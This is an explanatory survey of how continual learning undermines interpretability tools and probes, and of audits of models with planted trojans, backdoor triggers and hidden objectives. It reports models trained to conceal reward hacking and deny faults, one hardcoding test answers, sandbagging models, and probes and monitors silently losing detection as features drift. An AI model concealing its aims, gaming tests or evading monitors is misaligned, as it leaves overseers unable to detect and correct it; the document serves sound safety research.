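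## What happens to an interpretation when the model keeps learning

An interpretation describes a network as it was when someone studied it. A developer who deliberately changes the weights, as in latent adversarial training, knows when to recheck her tools. But continual learning, or learning after deployment, can change a system every time someone uses it. How much of an earlier analysis still applies depends on whether the system learns through its context, its stored memories or its weights.

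### Learning in context, in memory and in the weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned. They give each system a state z, which can include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights. The system draws its output for an input x from a distribution that depends on both:

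p(output | z, x)

The same input to a frozen system leads to the same distribution for every user on every day, because z never changes. If the system keeps learning, z changes with experience, so two copies released on the same morning can behave differently by the evening.

The simplest level is learning in context. Information builds up in the text the model is working from and disappears when the session ends. The weights stay the same, so the circuits, dictionaries and probes from before release still describe the right network. A researcher who has found an induction head knows how the model continues a repeated pattern, but the user's text determines which pattern it continues. Long sessions can also take a model beyond the conditions in which researchers tested it. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current models lose accuracy in long contexts and their safeguards can weaken over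 many turns.

At the next level, the system writes to an external store, such as a file of notes or a record of past conversations, and reads it in later sessions. The weights are still fixed, but even a perfect account of them leaves out the memories, which also help determine the behaviour. An auditor can't examine memories that don't exist yet, and an agent that has worked for months may act on thousands of them. If the memories are in plain language, people can at least read them and delete the harmful ones. That is much harder if the system stores them as lists of numbers.

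At the third level, the model's weights change as it learns from experience. A circuit found before release may still be there, or it may have moved or stopped working, and the original analysis can't show which.

| Where the system learns | What changes | What an analysis made before release still covers |
|---|---|---|
| In context | The text the model works from, until the session ends | The network's mechanisms, as far as researchers tested them on similar contexts |
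| In stored memory | Notes and files that carry over to later sessions | The network's mechanisms, but not the effect of memories added later |
| In the weights | The network itself | The version that researchers analysed; later versions need checking |

### How far deployed systems change their weights

Models already routinely learn in context and through memory, but changing their weights during use was still a research topic when Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in May 2026. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), large developers usually collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then replace the old one, and the weights stay fixed between versions. The essay adds that outsiders get little information about how often this happens.

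Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The article also reports a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik said that current systems still stop learning once developers deploy them, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

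Google has built a prototype, Hope, with parts that update at different speeds. It did better than a standard transformer on several language tests, but an IBM researcher quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* said the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns user feedback on small specialised models into new training data. The company says the service tests each update against real traffic before rollout, so it produces frequent releases rather than a model that changes mid-conversation.

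The objection from continual learning therefore applies mainly to systems that the large developers are not known to have released. Ordinary version updates raise a milder form of it, because a developer who reuses last year's probe on this year's model also assumes that nothing important has changed.

### The last-mover advantage

At present, safety work comes near the end of development. A developer trains a model on a huge amount of text, teaches it how to behave, tests it and releases it. The weights don't change after that, so the final adjustments stay in place. The 2026 online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. If a model learns on the job, the last influence on it is experience that nobody chose with safety in mind.

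The essay compares this with how someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about time, though nobody set out to make them dishonest. The Oxford Martin essay imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, which learns from whether its users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them are security professionals or annoyed developers with legitimate needs. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that an objection usually means it should have helped. Its refusals weaken although nobody attacked it, and the report that certified them now describes an earlier model.

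Continual learning could also weaken safeguards other than audits. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training text so that a model never learns it, but a model that keeps learning could learn it later. An agent that learned from its monitor's verdicts would in effect be training against the monitor.

How serious this is depends on whether the updates are bounded and legible. The essay calls updates bounded if they can't take a system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. A notebook in plain English with a size limit is both. A developer who finds something worrying in it can erase the entry and get the tested system back. Unlimited changes to the weights are neither bounded nor, with current tools, legible.

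Developers can also keep the advantage by testing each update before users receive it. The essay predicts that companies will do something like this, keeping agents with unbounded updates mostly for internal use and releasing snapshots about as fast as they can test them, but warns that competition from open models could push companies towards riskier releases. The argument shows only that safety work has to keep pace with learning, not that it becomes impossible. Interpretability is one of the slower kinds of safety work.

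### How a feature fades or rotates

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues explain what weight changes do to a feature with a small mathematical model in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026). They assume that a layer's activation is a sum of feature vectors φ, each multiplied by the strength f of that feature in the input:

a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + ...

A reader r extracts one feature by taking the dot product r·a. The reader can be a later part of the network or a researcher's probe. Suppose that φ = (1, 0), that r = (1, 0), and that only this feature is present, at strength 1. The reading is 1. Further training can then change φ in two ways:

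fading: φ becomes (0.5, 0), and the reading falls to 0.5

rotation by 60 degrees: φ becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the reading also falls to 0.5

The old reader gives the same result whether the feature has rotated or faded. After the rotation, the feature is as strong as before, so a new reader pointing along (0.5, 0.87) recovers the full reading of 1, but fading leaves less signal to read. Masip and colleagues call the mismatch between a feature and its old reader "readout misalignment".

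A rotation can also do lasting harm if it brings the feature closer to another one. Masip and colleagues measure how exclusively a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity:

C = (φ·φ)² / sum over all features j of (φ·φⱼ)²

With a second feature at (0, 1), the original φ has a capacity of 1 because the two are perpendicular. After the 60-degree rotation, its dot product with the second feature is 0.87, and its capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57. If the rotated feature then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.25. No later layer can fully undo this loss, because reading either feature now picks up some of the other.

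### Which features training disturbs

In the same model, gradient descent on a new task changes a feature by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ Sᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the step size, w is the new task's reader, and γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how much that reader picks up from feature j. Sᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j, and βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the correct answer. If a feature never appears in the new task, its S and β are both zero, and training on that task doesn't change it. If a feature appears often but should contribute nothing to the answer, training moves its γ toward zero.

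For example, suppose φ = (1, 0) and a new reader w = (0.6, 0.8) is held fixed for simplicity. The feature is present at strength 1 in every example, and the correct answer is always 0, so S = 1 and β = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first update adds −0.1 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−0.036, −0.048), to φ. The updates stop when φ reaches (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to w. The feature has then rotated by 37 degrees and lost a fifth of its length. The original reader now outputs 0.64, and the best new reader of unit length would output 0.8.

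CodeBot's refusals could be vulnerable to further training if they depend on a feature for harmful requests. Months of routine coding would rarely activate that feature, so training on that work would change it little. Training on arguments about refusals would activate it constantly and reward the model for ignoring it. Inactive features can still weaken because many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If weight decay shortened a feature vector by 0.01 per cent per step, the vector would lose half its length in about 6,900 steps.

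Masip and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with five tasks in sequence. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but each task depended on only some of them. It was much milder when the tasks used separate features. Adding layers made forgetting worse in both cases, probably because a feature in a deep layer depends on all the layers before it.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026), another toy study, found that features were most likely to lose strength when they were weakly represented and also overlapped heavily with others. Strongly represented features resisted this loss even when the overlap was high. If this carries over to large models, a faint feature that an auditor could barely find may also be the first to disappear.

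### When a fixed probe stops detecting

A probe is also a reader, so the model shows how a probe can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose a probe's score averages 0 on harmless inputs and 4 on deceptive ones, a separation of 4, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If the developer accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the threshold is 2.33 and the probe detects about 95 per cent of deceptive inputs.

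Now the model keeps learning, and the feature rotates while the probe stays fixed. The separation becomes 4 times the cosine of the angle:

| Rotation of the feature | Separation | Share of deceptive inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4.0 | 95% |
| 20 degrees | 3.8 | 92% |
| 40 degrees | 3.1 | 77% |
| 60 degrees | 2.0 | 37% |
| 80 degrees | 0.7 | 5% |

The false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent throughout, since nothing has changed for harmless inputs. A developer who watches only the number of alarms may therefore notice nothing, particularly if deception is rare. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because detecting 95 per cent again at a separation of 2 would mean false alarms on 37 per cent of harmless inputs.

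A new probe pointed along the feature's new direction restores the separation of 4 if the feature has only rotated and the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the feature has instead faded to half its strength while the noise has stayed the same, no linear probe can detect more than 37 per cent of cases at that false-alarm rate.

### Evidence that mechanisms persist

This arithmetic does not determine how far features rotate in practice, and several studies from 2024 suggest that much of a network's structure survives further training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of pretraining in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that carried out a step sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. An explanation of the algorithm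 can therefore remain correct after one that names specific heads has become outdated. This stability is more useful for understanding a model than for monitoring it, because a monitor has to read particular activations at a particular place.

Dictionaries can also keep working after further training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still reconstructs the model's activations after chat training, though this failed in one family of models. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that each latent keeps its meaning, or that the dictionary has latents for what the model learned during chat training.

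*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, examines one ability of Llama 7B, keeping track of which object is in which box. When developers trained the model further on subjects such as mathematics, the improved models used largely the same circuit as the original, but it worked better. In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan cites a related finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to add shallow "wrappers" around existing circuits.

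This evidence supports reusing an explanation after an ordinary round of fine-tuning, provided someone checks it. It is less reassuring about safety behaviour, which developers usually add late in training. Chan quotes research showing that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safeguards. She also describes how someone turned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text. If chat training only adds a thin layer over older mechanisms, further training may remove that layer even though the older mechanisms will persist.

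A circuit can also stay unchanged while the behaviour it supports disappears. Suppose one circuit adds 3 to the score for refusing a request, and another adds 2 to the score for helping. The model refuses because that score is higher. If further learning raises the second number to 4, the model helps, even though the refusal circuit has not changed.

### One round of fine-tuning and thousands of updates

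Most of the evidence for persistence comes from continuous pretraining or from one round of fine-tuning. A model that learned from its users would go through many small updates on changing material, and their effects could add up.

Suppose each update rotates a feature by 1 degree. If every rotation is in the same direction, the feature turns 60 degrees in 60 updates. If the directions are random in a space with thousands of dimensions, each rotation is nearly perpendicular to the ones before it, so the expected cosine with the original direction after n updates is (cos 1°)ⁿ. That takes about 4,550 updates to fall to 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. Steady pressure, like the pressure on CodeBot to give in, therefore turns the feature this far about 75 times as fast as random drift. An experiment that trains a model on varied data may be a poor guide to how a model changes under steady pressure.

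How much a model forgets over a longer sequence of tasks also depends on the model. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two open models on eight tasks in a row, from classifying opinions in Chinese to completing code. By the end, Gemma 2 9B kept on average 69 per cent of the score it had reached on each task just after learning it, while Llama 3.1 8B kept 92 per cent. These figures measure performance rather than changes in circuits, and eight tasks is far short of months of use. But they show that a result from one family of models can't be assumed to hold for another.

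Ning and colleagues also found that the public sparse autoencoders for the Llama model explained only about 57 per cent of the variance in its activations on their data, so they trained their own, which explained about 90 per cent. The data and the design of the autoencoders may account for some of the gap, but it is still a reason for developers to measure reconstruction again before relying on an old dictionary.

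### Comparing one version with the next

A developer can study how two versions of a model differ without explaining the new one from scratch. The simplest method is to run both on the same prompts and subtract their activations. If the difference points in a consistent direction across prompts, that direction is a clue to what the model has learned.

An average can hide rare changes, though. If an update shifts the activations by 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is only 0.001. Looking at the largest differences would help only if the test set contains such a prompt.

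A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several versions together and describes all of them with one list of latents:

f = ReLU(W_old a_old + W_new a_new + b)

a_old ≈ D_old f + c_old

a_new ≈ D_new f + c_new

Each latent therefore has one direction in the old version and another in the new one. If the old direction is (2, 0) and the new one is (0.5, 0.87), the feature has lost half its strength and rotated by 60 degrees. The developer can estimate fading and rotation separately, so she can see whether a new probe is likely to help.

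Masip and colleagues tried this on a small vision transformer that learned to classify ten kinds of image in five stages, two at a time. They trained a crosscoder on the versions from all the stages, repeated the experiment four times and followed the five most important features of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell while the overlap between features stayed fairly stable. To test whether the old readers caused the drop, the researchers built new ones from the features' current directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely improved for the others, so fading seemed to be the main cause.

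That would be a problem for anyone hoping to keep up with a changing model by retraining probes. But Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary, and features overlapped more in a variant where the model had to choose among all the classes at once. They also warn that a crosscoder has the usual problems of sparse autoencoders, including absorption and dictionaries that vary between runs, so a change in a latent may come from the model or from the crosscoder itself.

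### Persona vectors and new probes

Tracking a few chosen directions takes much less compute than training a crosscoder. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, and researchers find it the same way they find a steering vector. During further training, the developer can measure how far the model's activations move along each vector.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) on two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used vectors for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and fine-tuned the models on data that encouraged these traits and others. How far fine-tuning shifted a model's activations along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. The vectors came from the models before fine-tuning, so the correlation is some evidence that they kept their meaning through one round of it.

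After a thousand rounds, a persona vector could no longer match its trait, just as a fixed probe could become outdated. It can also reveal changes only in traits that somebody thought to track. Penalising movement along the vector during training could make it unreliable, as with any monitor.

Retraining a probe takes little computing, but the developer needs labelled examples from the current model. For harmful requests, she can run her old texts through the current model and keep their labels, because whether a request is harmful depends only on the text. Deception is harder because the label depends on what the model was doing. A false answer that was a lie from last month's version may be an honest mistake from the current one, so the old label may be wrong.

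She also has to know when to retrain. Testing on a fixed set of 100 known deceptive examples would easily reveal the fall from 95 to 37 per cent, but it wouldn't reliably reveal the fall to 92 per cent that comes with a 20-degree rotation, because chance alone moves the result by about 2 percentage points either way. The test also covers only the forms of deception in the set.

### Using sparse autoencoders to limit drift

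Developers could also try to stop features from moving. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Ning and colleagues argue that this is too imprecise for language models, because one weight serves many features. In their tests, protecting the neurons that mattered for one task constrained another task's features 91 to 96 per cent as much as the first task's. Protecting SAE latents instead reduced this to between 43 and 61 per cent.

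Their method keeps a sparse autoencoder fixed while the model trains. For each latent, it measures the drift d, which is the average absolute change in activation from a reference version, and adds a penalty if d exceeds a budget ε:

penalty = max(0, d − ε)²

With a budget of 0.1, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.04. A second term requires the latents the new task uses to change by a minimum amount, so that the model still learns. One variant of the method stores no old data and protects the latents the new task doesn't use. The other stores activations from 200 examples of each earlier task and is meant to keep every latent steady on those examples.

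The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B on the eight tasks. O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of extra weights, uses no sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Share of each task's score retained | Final average score | Seconds per training step | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69% | 0.379 | 1.70 | None |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 90% | 0.524 | 1.80 | 6.5 GB |
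| SAE, no stored data | 93% | 0.539 | 1.88 | 197 KB |
| SAE, stored activations | 97% | 0.559 | 2.26 | 1.4 GB |
| O-LoRA | 97% | 0.627 | 1.78 | 0.45 GB |

The SAE methods clearly reduce forgetting, with modest overhead. But the version without stored data beat elastic weight consolidation by no more than the variation between runs, and O-LoRA had the best final score. On ten biomedical tasks, however, the variant that stores activations scored 0.620, well ahead of O-LoRA at 0.509.

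*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) presents a related method for image classifiers. After each task, the method trains a new sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for stored images. It uses the autoencoder to find which changes to each image's activations would affect the latents most, and penalises those changes from then on. With a pretrained vision transformer, accuracy was 3 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best conventional method tested, depending on the dataset. Results were more mixed for a smaller network trained from scratch. Even with the pretrained model, accuracy on old tasks fell by 15 to 34 points from its peak. The method also needs more memory with each task, because it keeps a set of constraints from every earlier one.

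Both teams measured how well a model still performs its old tasks. Keeping an old interpretation valid is a different goal, and the two conflict in one respect. A penalty on latent drift acts only on what the dictionary represents, so training can still change the part of the activations that the reconstruction omits. A model could then appear stable when measured with the sparse autoencoder because training has shifted the changes into the part that its latents don't capture. Neither experiment covered refusals or deception, and Faber and colleagues do not claim that the directions they protect correspond to individual concepts.

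### What it costs to repeat an audit

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately for each user. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute. That would be 720,000 new versions a day. Re-explaining even one model in full after daily updates would take a lot of compute. If new dictionaries took 1,000 GPU-hours for each update, the low end for the circuit methods that Barez and colleagues describe, a year of daily updates would take 365,000 GPU-hours.

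The Oxford Martin essay suggests checking only the mechanisms that matter. If researchers had identified the 50 features behind a model's refusals, they could check those after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before the behaviour changed. The experiments by Ning and colleagues suggest that such checks need little extra computation. Their less demanding variant compared 16,384 latents at each of three layers with the original model at every training step, and training took only 11 per cent longer. But the essay acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature methods for following a mechanism as a model learns. The 50 features would also have to be the right ones, and the example of the refusal circuit with a fixed score of 3 shows that they could all survive while the model stopped refusing.

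Another option is to run a full audit only when drift passes a limit, but someone then has to decide how much drift is dangerous. For the probe in the example, 20 degrees of drift hardly matters and 60 degrees is disastrous, but nobody has comparable figures for a real model's refusals.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer forecasting behaviour to re-explaining the network. They propose running many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release, testing them at intervals and training a monitor to predict how a given copy will change. This wouldn't require understanding the mechanism, but small differences between copies would have to stay small. If an initial difference of one part in a million doubled with each update, it would be about as large as the whole quantity after 20 updates, and forecasts beyond that point would be worthless.

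They also recognise that a simulation in which every copy turns out well can't rule out a rare history that ends badly. An auditor who searches a fixed model and finds nothing has the same problem. Part of their remedy is to change the system's design. Developers could limit how much experience it accumulates, and pause or reverse its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

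## Tests on models with planted faults and hidden aims

An auditor who searches an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or her tools have failed. To test the tools, researchers train a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen, and often to deny it, then see which investigators can find the fault without being told what it is. Every investigator can use black-box methods, but only some also get tools that read the model's activations.

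The difference between the groups' success rates matters more than either rate alone. If investigators with an SAE find the fault 40 per cent of the time, and others find it 35 per cent of the time just by chatting to the model, the SAE has contributed very little.

### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They planted 12 trojans by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, about one in 3,000 for most trojans. Four trojans responded to a small picture pasted into the photograph, four to a texture spread over the whole image, and four to an ordinary object. For instance, a smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time, and a real fork made it answer "cicada" 30.8 per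 cent of the time. Accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would have shown little sign of the trojans.

The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the pixels with the most influence on the network's answer. They gave these tools images that contained the trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't have, and measured how well the highlighted area matched it. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which ignores the network.

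Nine other tools, two of them new, did not need images with the trigger. They started from the answer a trojan produces, such as "bullfrog", and searched for image features that make the network give it. Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best success rate was 49 per cent, and no tool worked on the textures.

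The tool closest to mechanistic interpretability did poorly. It picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that did most to raise the score for the trojan's answer, then generated an image to activate each one. People learned less from these images than from images that maximised the score for that answer. Casper and colleagues thought the network probably recognised a trigger through several neurons at once, and that many of the chosen neurons had little to do with it. SAEs, which came later, address the problem of recognition being spread across several neurons. The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks. One of them adjusts an image generator until it produces a patch that fools the network wherever the patch appears.

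These tools would do even worse than 49 per cent in practice, because an engineer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which of the 1,000 answers is affected and doesn't have a list of eight possible triggers to choose from.

### Two programs to recover

Each of Casper's two 2023 puzzles presented a small trained network. Beyond finding a trigger, solvers had to work out the network's mechanism and recover the program that had labelled its training data. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started on both puzzles at a hackathon (*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, 2023).

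The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. The labelling program compared each image with one fixed image, pixel by pixel, and added up the differences. It assigned the label 1 if the total was small or large and 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for that image and "anti-detectors" for images very unlike it, and output 1 when either responded. They confirmed this with causal interventions and causal scrubbing. Casper called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he had published the comparison image as a hint, and one person used it to work out the labelling program just by playing with the model.

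The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of numbers x and y. Its labelling program kept a running total that started at zero:

1. add 3 if x² < 200√y
2. subtract 2 if y² < 600√x
3. round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5
4. add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the total is below −3

The label was 0 if the final total was negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 100, the first step adds 3 and the third subtracts 5, so the total is −2 and the label is 0. Changing x to 5 makes the third step subtract only 2, so the total is 1 and the label is 1.

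Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network labelled the pairs, but argued that recovering the program was intractable because the network had never learned it. The network relied almost entirely on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each input, and seemed to label a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper called the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He also took it as a warning against assuming that networks contain neat programs. If they often interpolate instead, people may learn little about the task even from an excellent explanation.

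One small network with a deliberately odd labelling rule is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the puzzle does show a limit of every test with a planted fault. The researchers can check an investigator's description of the model's behaviour because they know what they trained it to do, but they can't check her explanation in the same way because they don't know which mechanism the model learned.

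### From human teams to an AI investigator

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the auditing exercise that Amodei cites in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

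The auditing game is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but weak evidence about which tools they need, because four teams are too few for a comparison and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that don't involve activations. They had the model write the user's next message, and they had it continue plain text outside any conversation. Either technique may reveal something the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The result therefore doesn't establish that SAEs were necessary. In another auditing game that year, about models that deliberately underperform on tests, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

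Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

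Each behaviour has four versions because Sheshadri and colleagues planted it in two ways and used two kinds of training against confession. They planted it with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. To stop the models from confessing, they collected prompts that drew a confession, then trained some models on rewritten replies that did not confess. They trained the others with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions, and these models confessed less often.

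The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. In each run it could chat with the target, usually had one other tool, and had to finish with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. There were 896 runs per tool, 16 on each of 56 targets.

### How the internal tools compared

With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. Three simple black-box tools made no real difference. Two of them, text completion and the writing of user messages, came from Marks and colleagues, and the third let the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply. But success rose sharply when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for these tools and collected the answers, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding. With scaffolding, the success rate was 58.0 per cent for text completion,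 53.2 per cent for user messages and 51.6 per cent for opening words.

Five of the tools used the model's internals. One listed the SAE latents most active on a set of general questions. Another, the logit lens, treated activations from partway through the model as if they were final, to see which words they would produce. A third, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary English. The other two used steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and one derived from prompts that tend to produce confessions.

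How much the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Average of the five internal tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten replies | About the same as chat alone | Modest gain at best |
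| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | No more than 2.1 points above chat alone |

Results varied widely between the tools. Honesty steering lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. On the models in the first row, it scored 11 percentage points below chat alone, so the other four internal tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

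The black-box tools' lead should also be discounted somewhat. A model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text, so text completion was well suited to finding the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted this way. Text completion's overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than having no additional tool.

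SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On a model trained on documents, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. Active latents for AI governance and criticism of government had prompted the investigator to ask about policy. But the investigator found it in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the scaffolded tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to develop their tools, so the test is less independent than most of the others. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When the scaffolded tool had that model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

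Some failures came from the investigator rather than the tool. One model hardcoded the answers to programming tests and presented them as general solutions. The SAE listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where investigators were offered plain text completion, they never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A better investigator might therefore learn more from an SAE, though it would probably learn more from chat too.

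In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. AuditBench tests the use he recommends, since the investigator doesn't know what to look for, but the SAE barely improved the investigator's results. The clue about programming tests partly supports Nanda's view, because the SAE supplied the start of a good hypothesis.

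Internal tools have clearly beaten prompting at a narrower task, identifying the subject of a model's fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the model's activations from before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject significantly more accurately than methods based on prompting. Developers can use this approach because they have the earlier versions of their own models, but it reveals only what changed between the two versions.

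### Detecting a backdoor and controlling it

A team that knows a model has a fault may want to find where in the model it arises and remove it there. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues tested whether SAEs can do this for a harmless backdoor. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had trained them to switch language when a prompt ends in a particular phrase. One phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

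They looked for latents that fire on the trigger but not on two kinds of control text, ordinary requests for translation and random samples of training data. The requests for translation matter because a latent for French, or for translating, would also fire when the trigger appears. Antoun and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it fires):

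F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that fires on all 100 triggered prompts and 25 times on the controls has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

They then tested whether the selected latents control the behaviour. They switched them off to see whether the model stopped changing language, and added a latent's direction on prompts without the trigger to see whether the model started. The table shows the best results for French at one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. The three figures in each row may come from different training runs.

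| Type of SAE | Triggered examples in its training data | Best F1 | Untriggered prompts that steering turned French | Fall in switching when latents were off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | 1% | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | 0.02% | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

In the last row, an SAE detected the trigger perfectly but gave almost no control over the behaviour. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues found that latents in the attention and MLP blocks often detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. The useful latents were in the residual stream, at the position of the trigger's last token, which earlier work had shown the signal passes through. German was easy to detect but hard to induce, probably because the models had seen little of it in training.

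This is encouraging for someone repairing a known backdoor, because a few latents are a smaller target than the whole bottleneck. Earlier researchers had found that disrupting the whole bottleneck could stop the trigger from working but also damaged the model's normal abilities. The experiment is much weaker evidence about finding a backdoor that nobody suspects, because Antoun and colleagues used the trigger to select the latents and, in the most successful cases, added it to the SAE's training data.

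The backdoor is also harder to spot by reading through a list of latents because it reuses the model's existing machinery for writing French. Part of what an auditor would find is an ordinary latent for French. In a more dangerous backdoor, the trigger might activate an ability that safety training normally suppresses.

### How Casper scored the work on sparse autoencoders

In May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. It turned out to be *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he scored the paper against them. For each thing to which he had given a probability p, the paper earned 1 − p if it did that thing and lost p if it did not. It did the three things he had rated at 99, 95 and 80 per cent. It did none of the other seven, whose probabilities ranged from 5 to 25 per cent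 and added up to 1.00:

score = (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − 1.00 = −0.74

He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score only weakly supports that. His probabilities add up to an expected total of 3.74 of the ten things, and the paper did three. If the predictions were independent, the total would typically vary by about one through chance.

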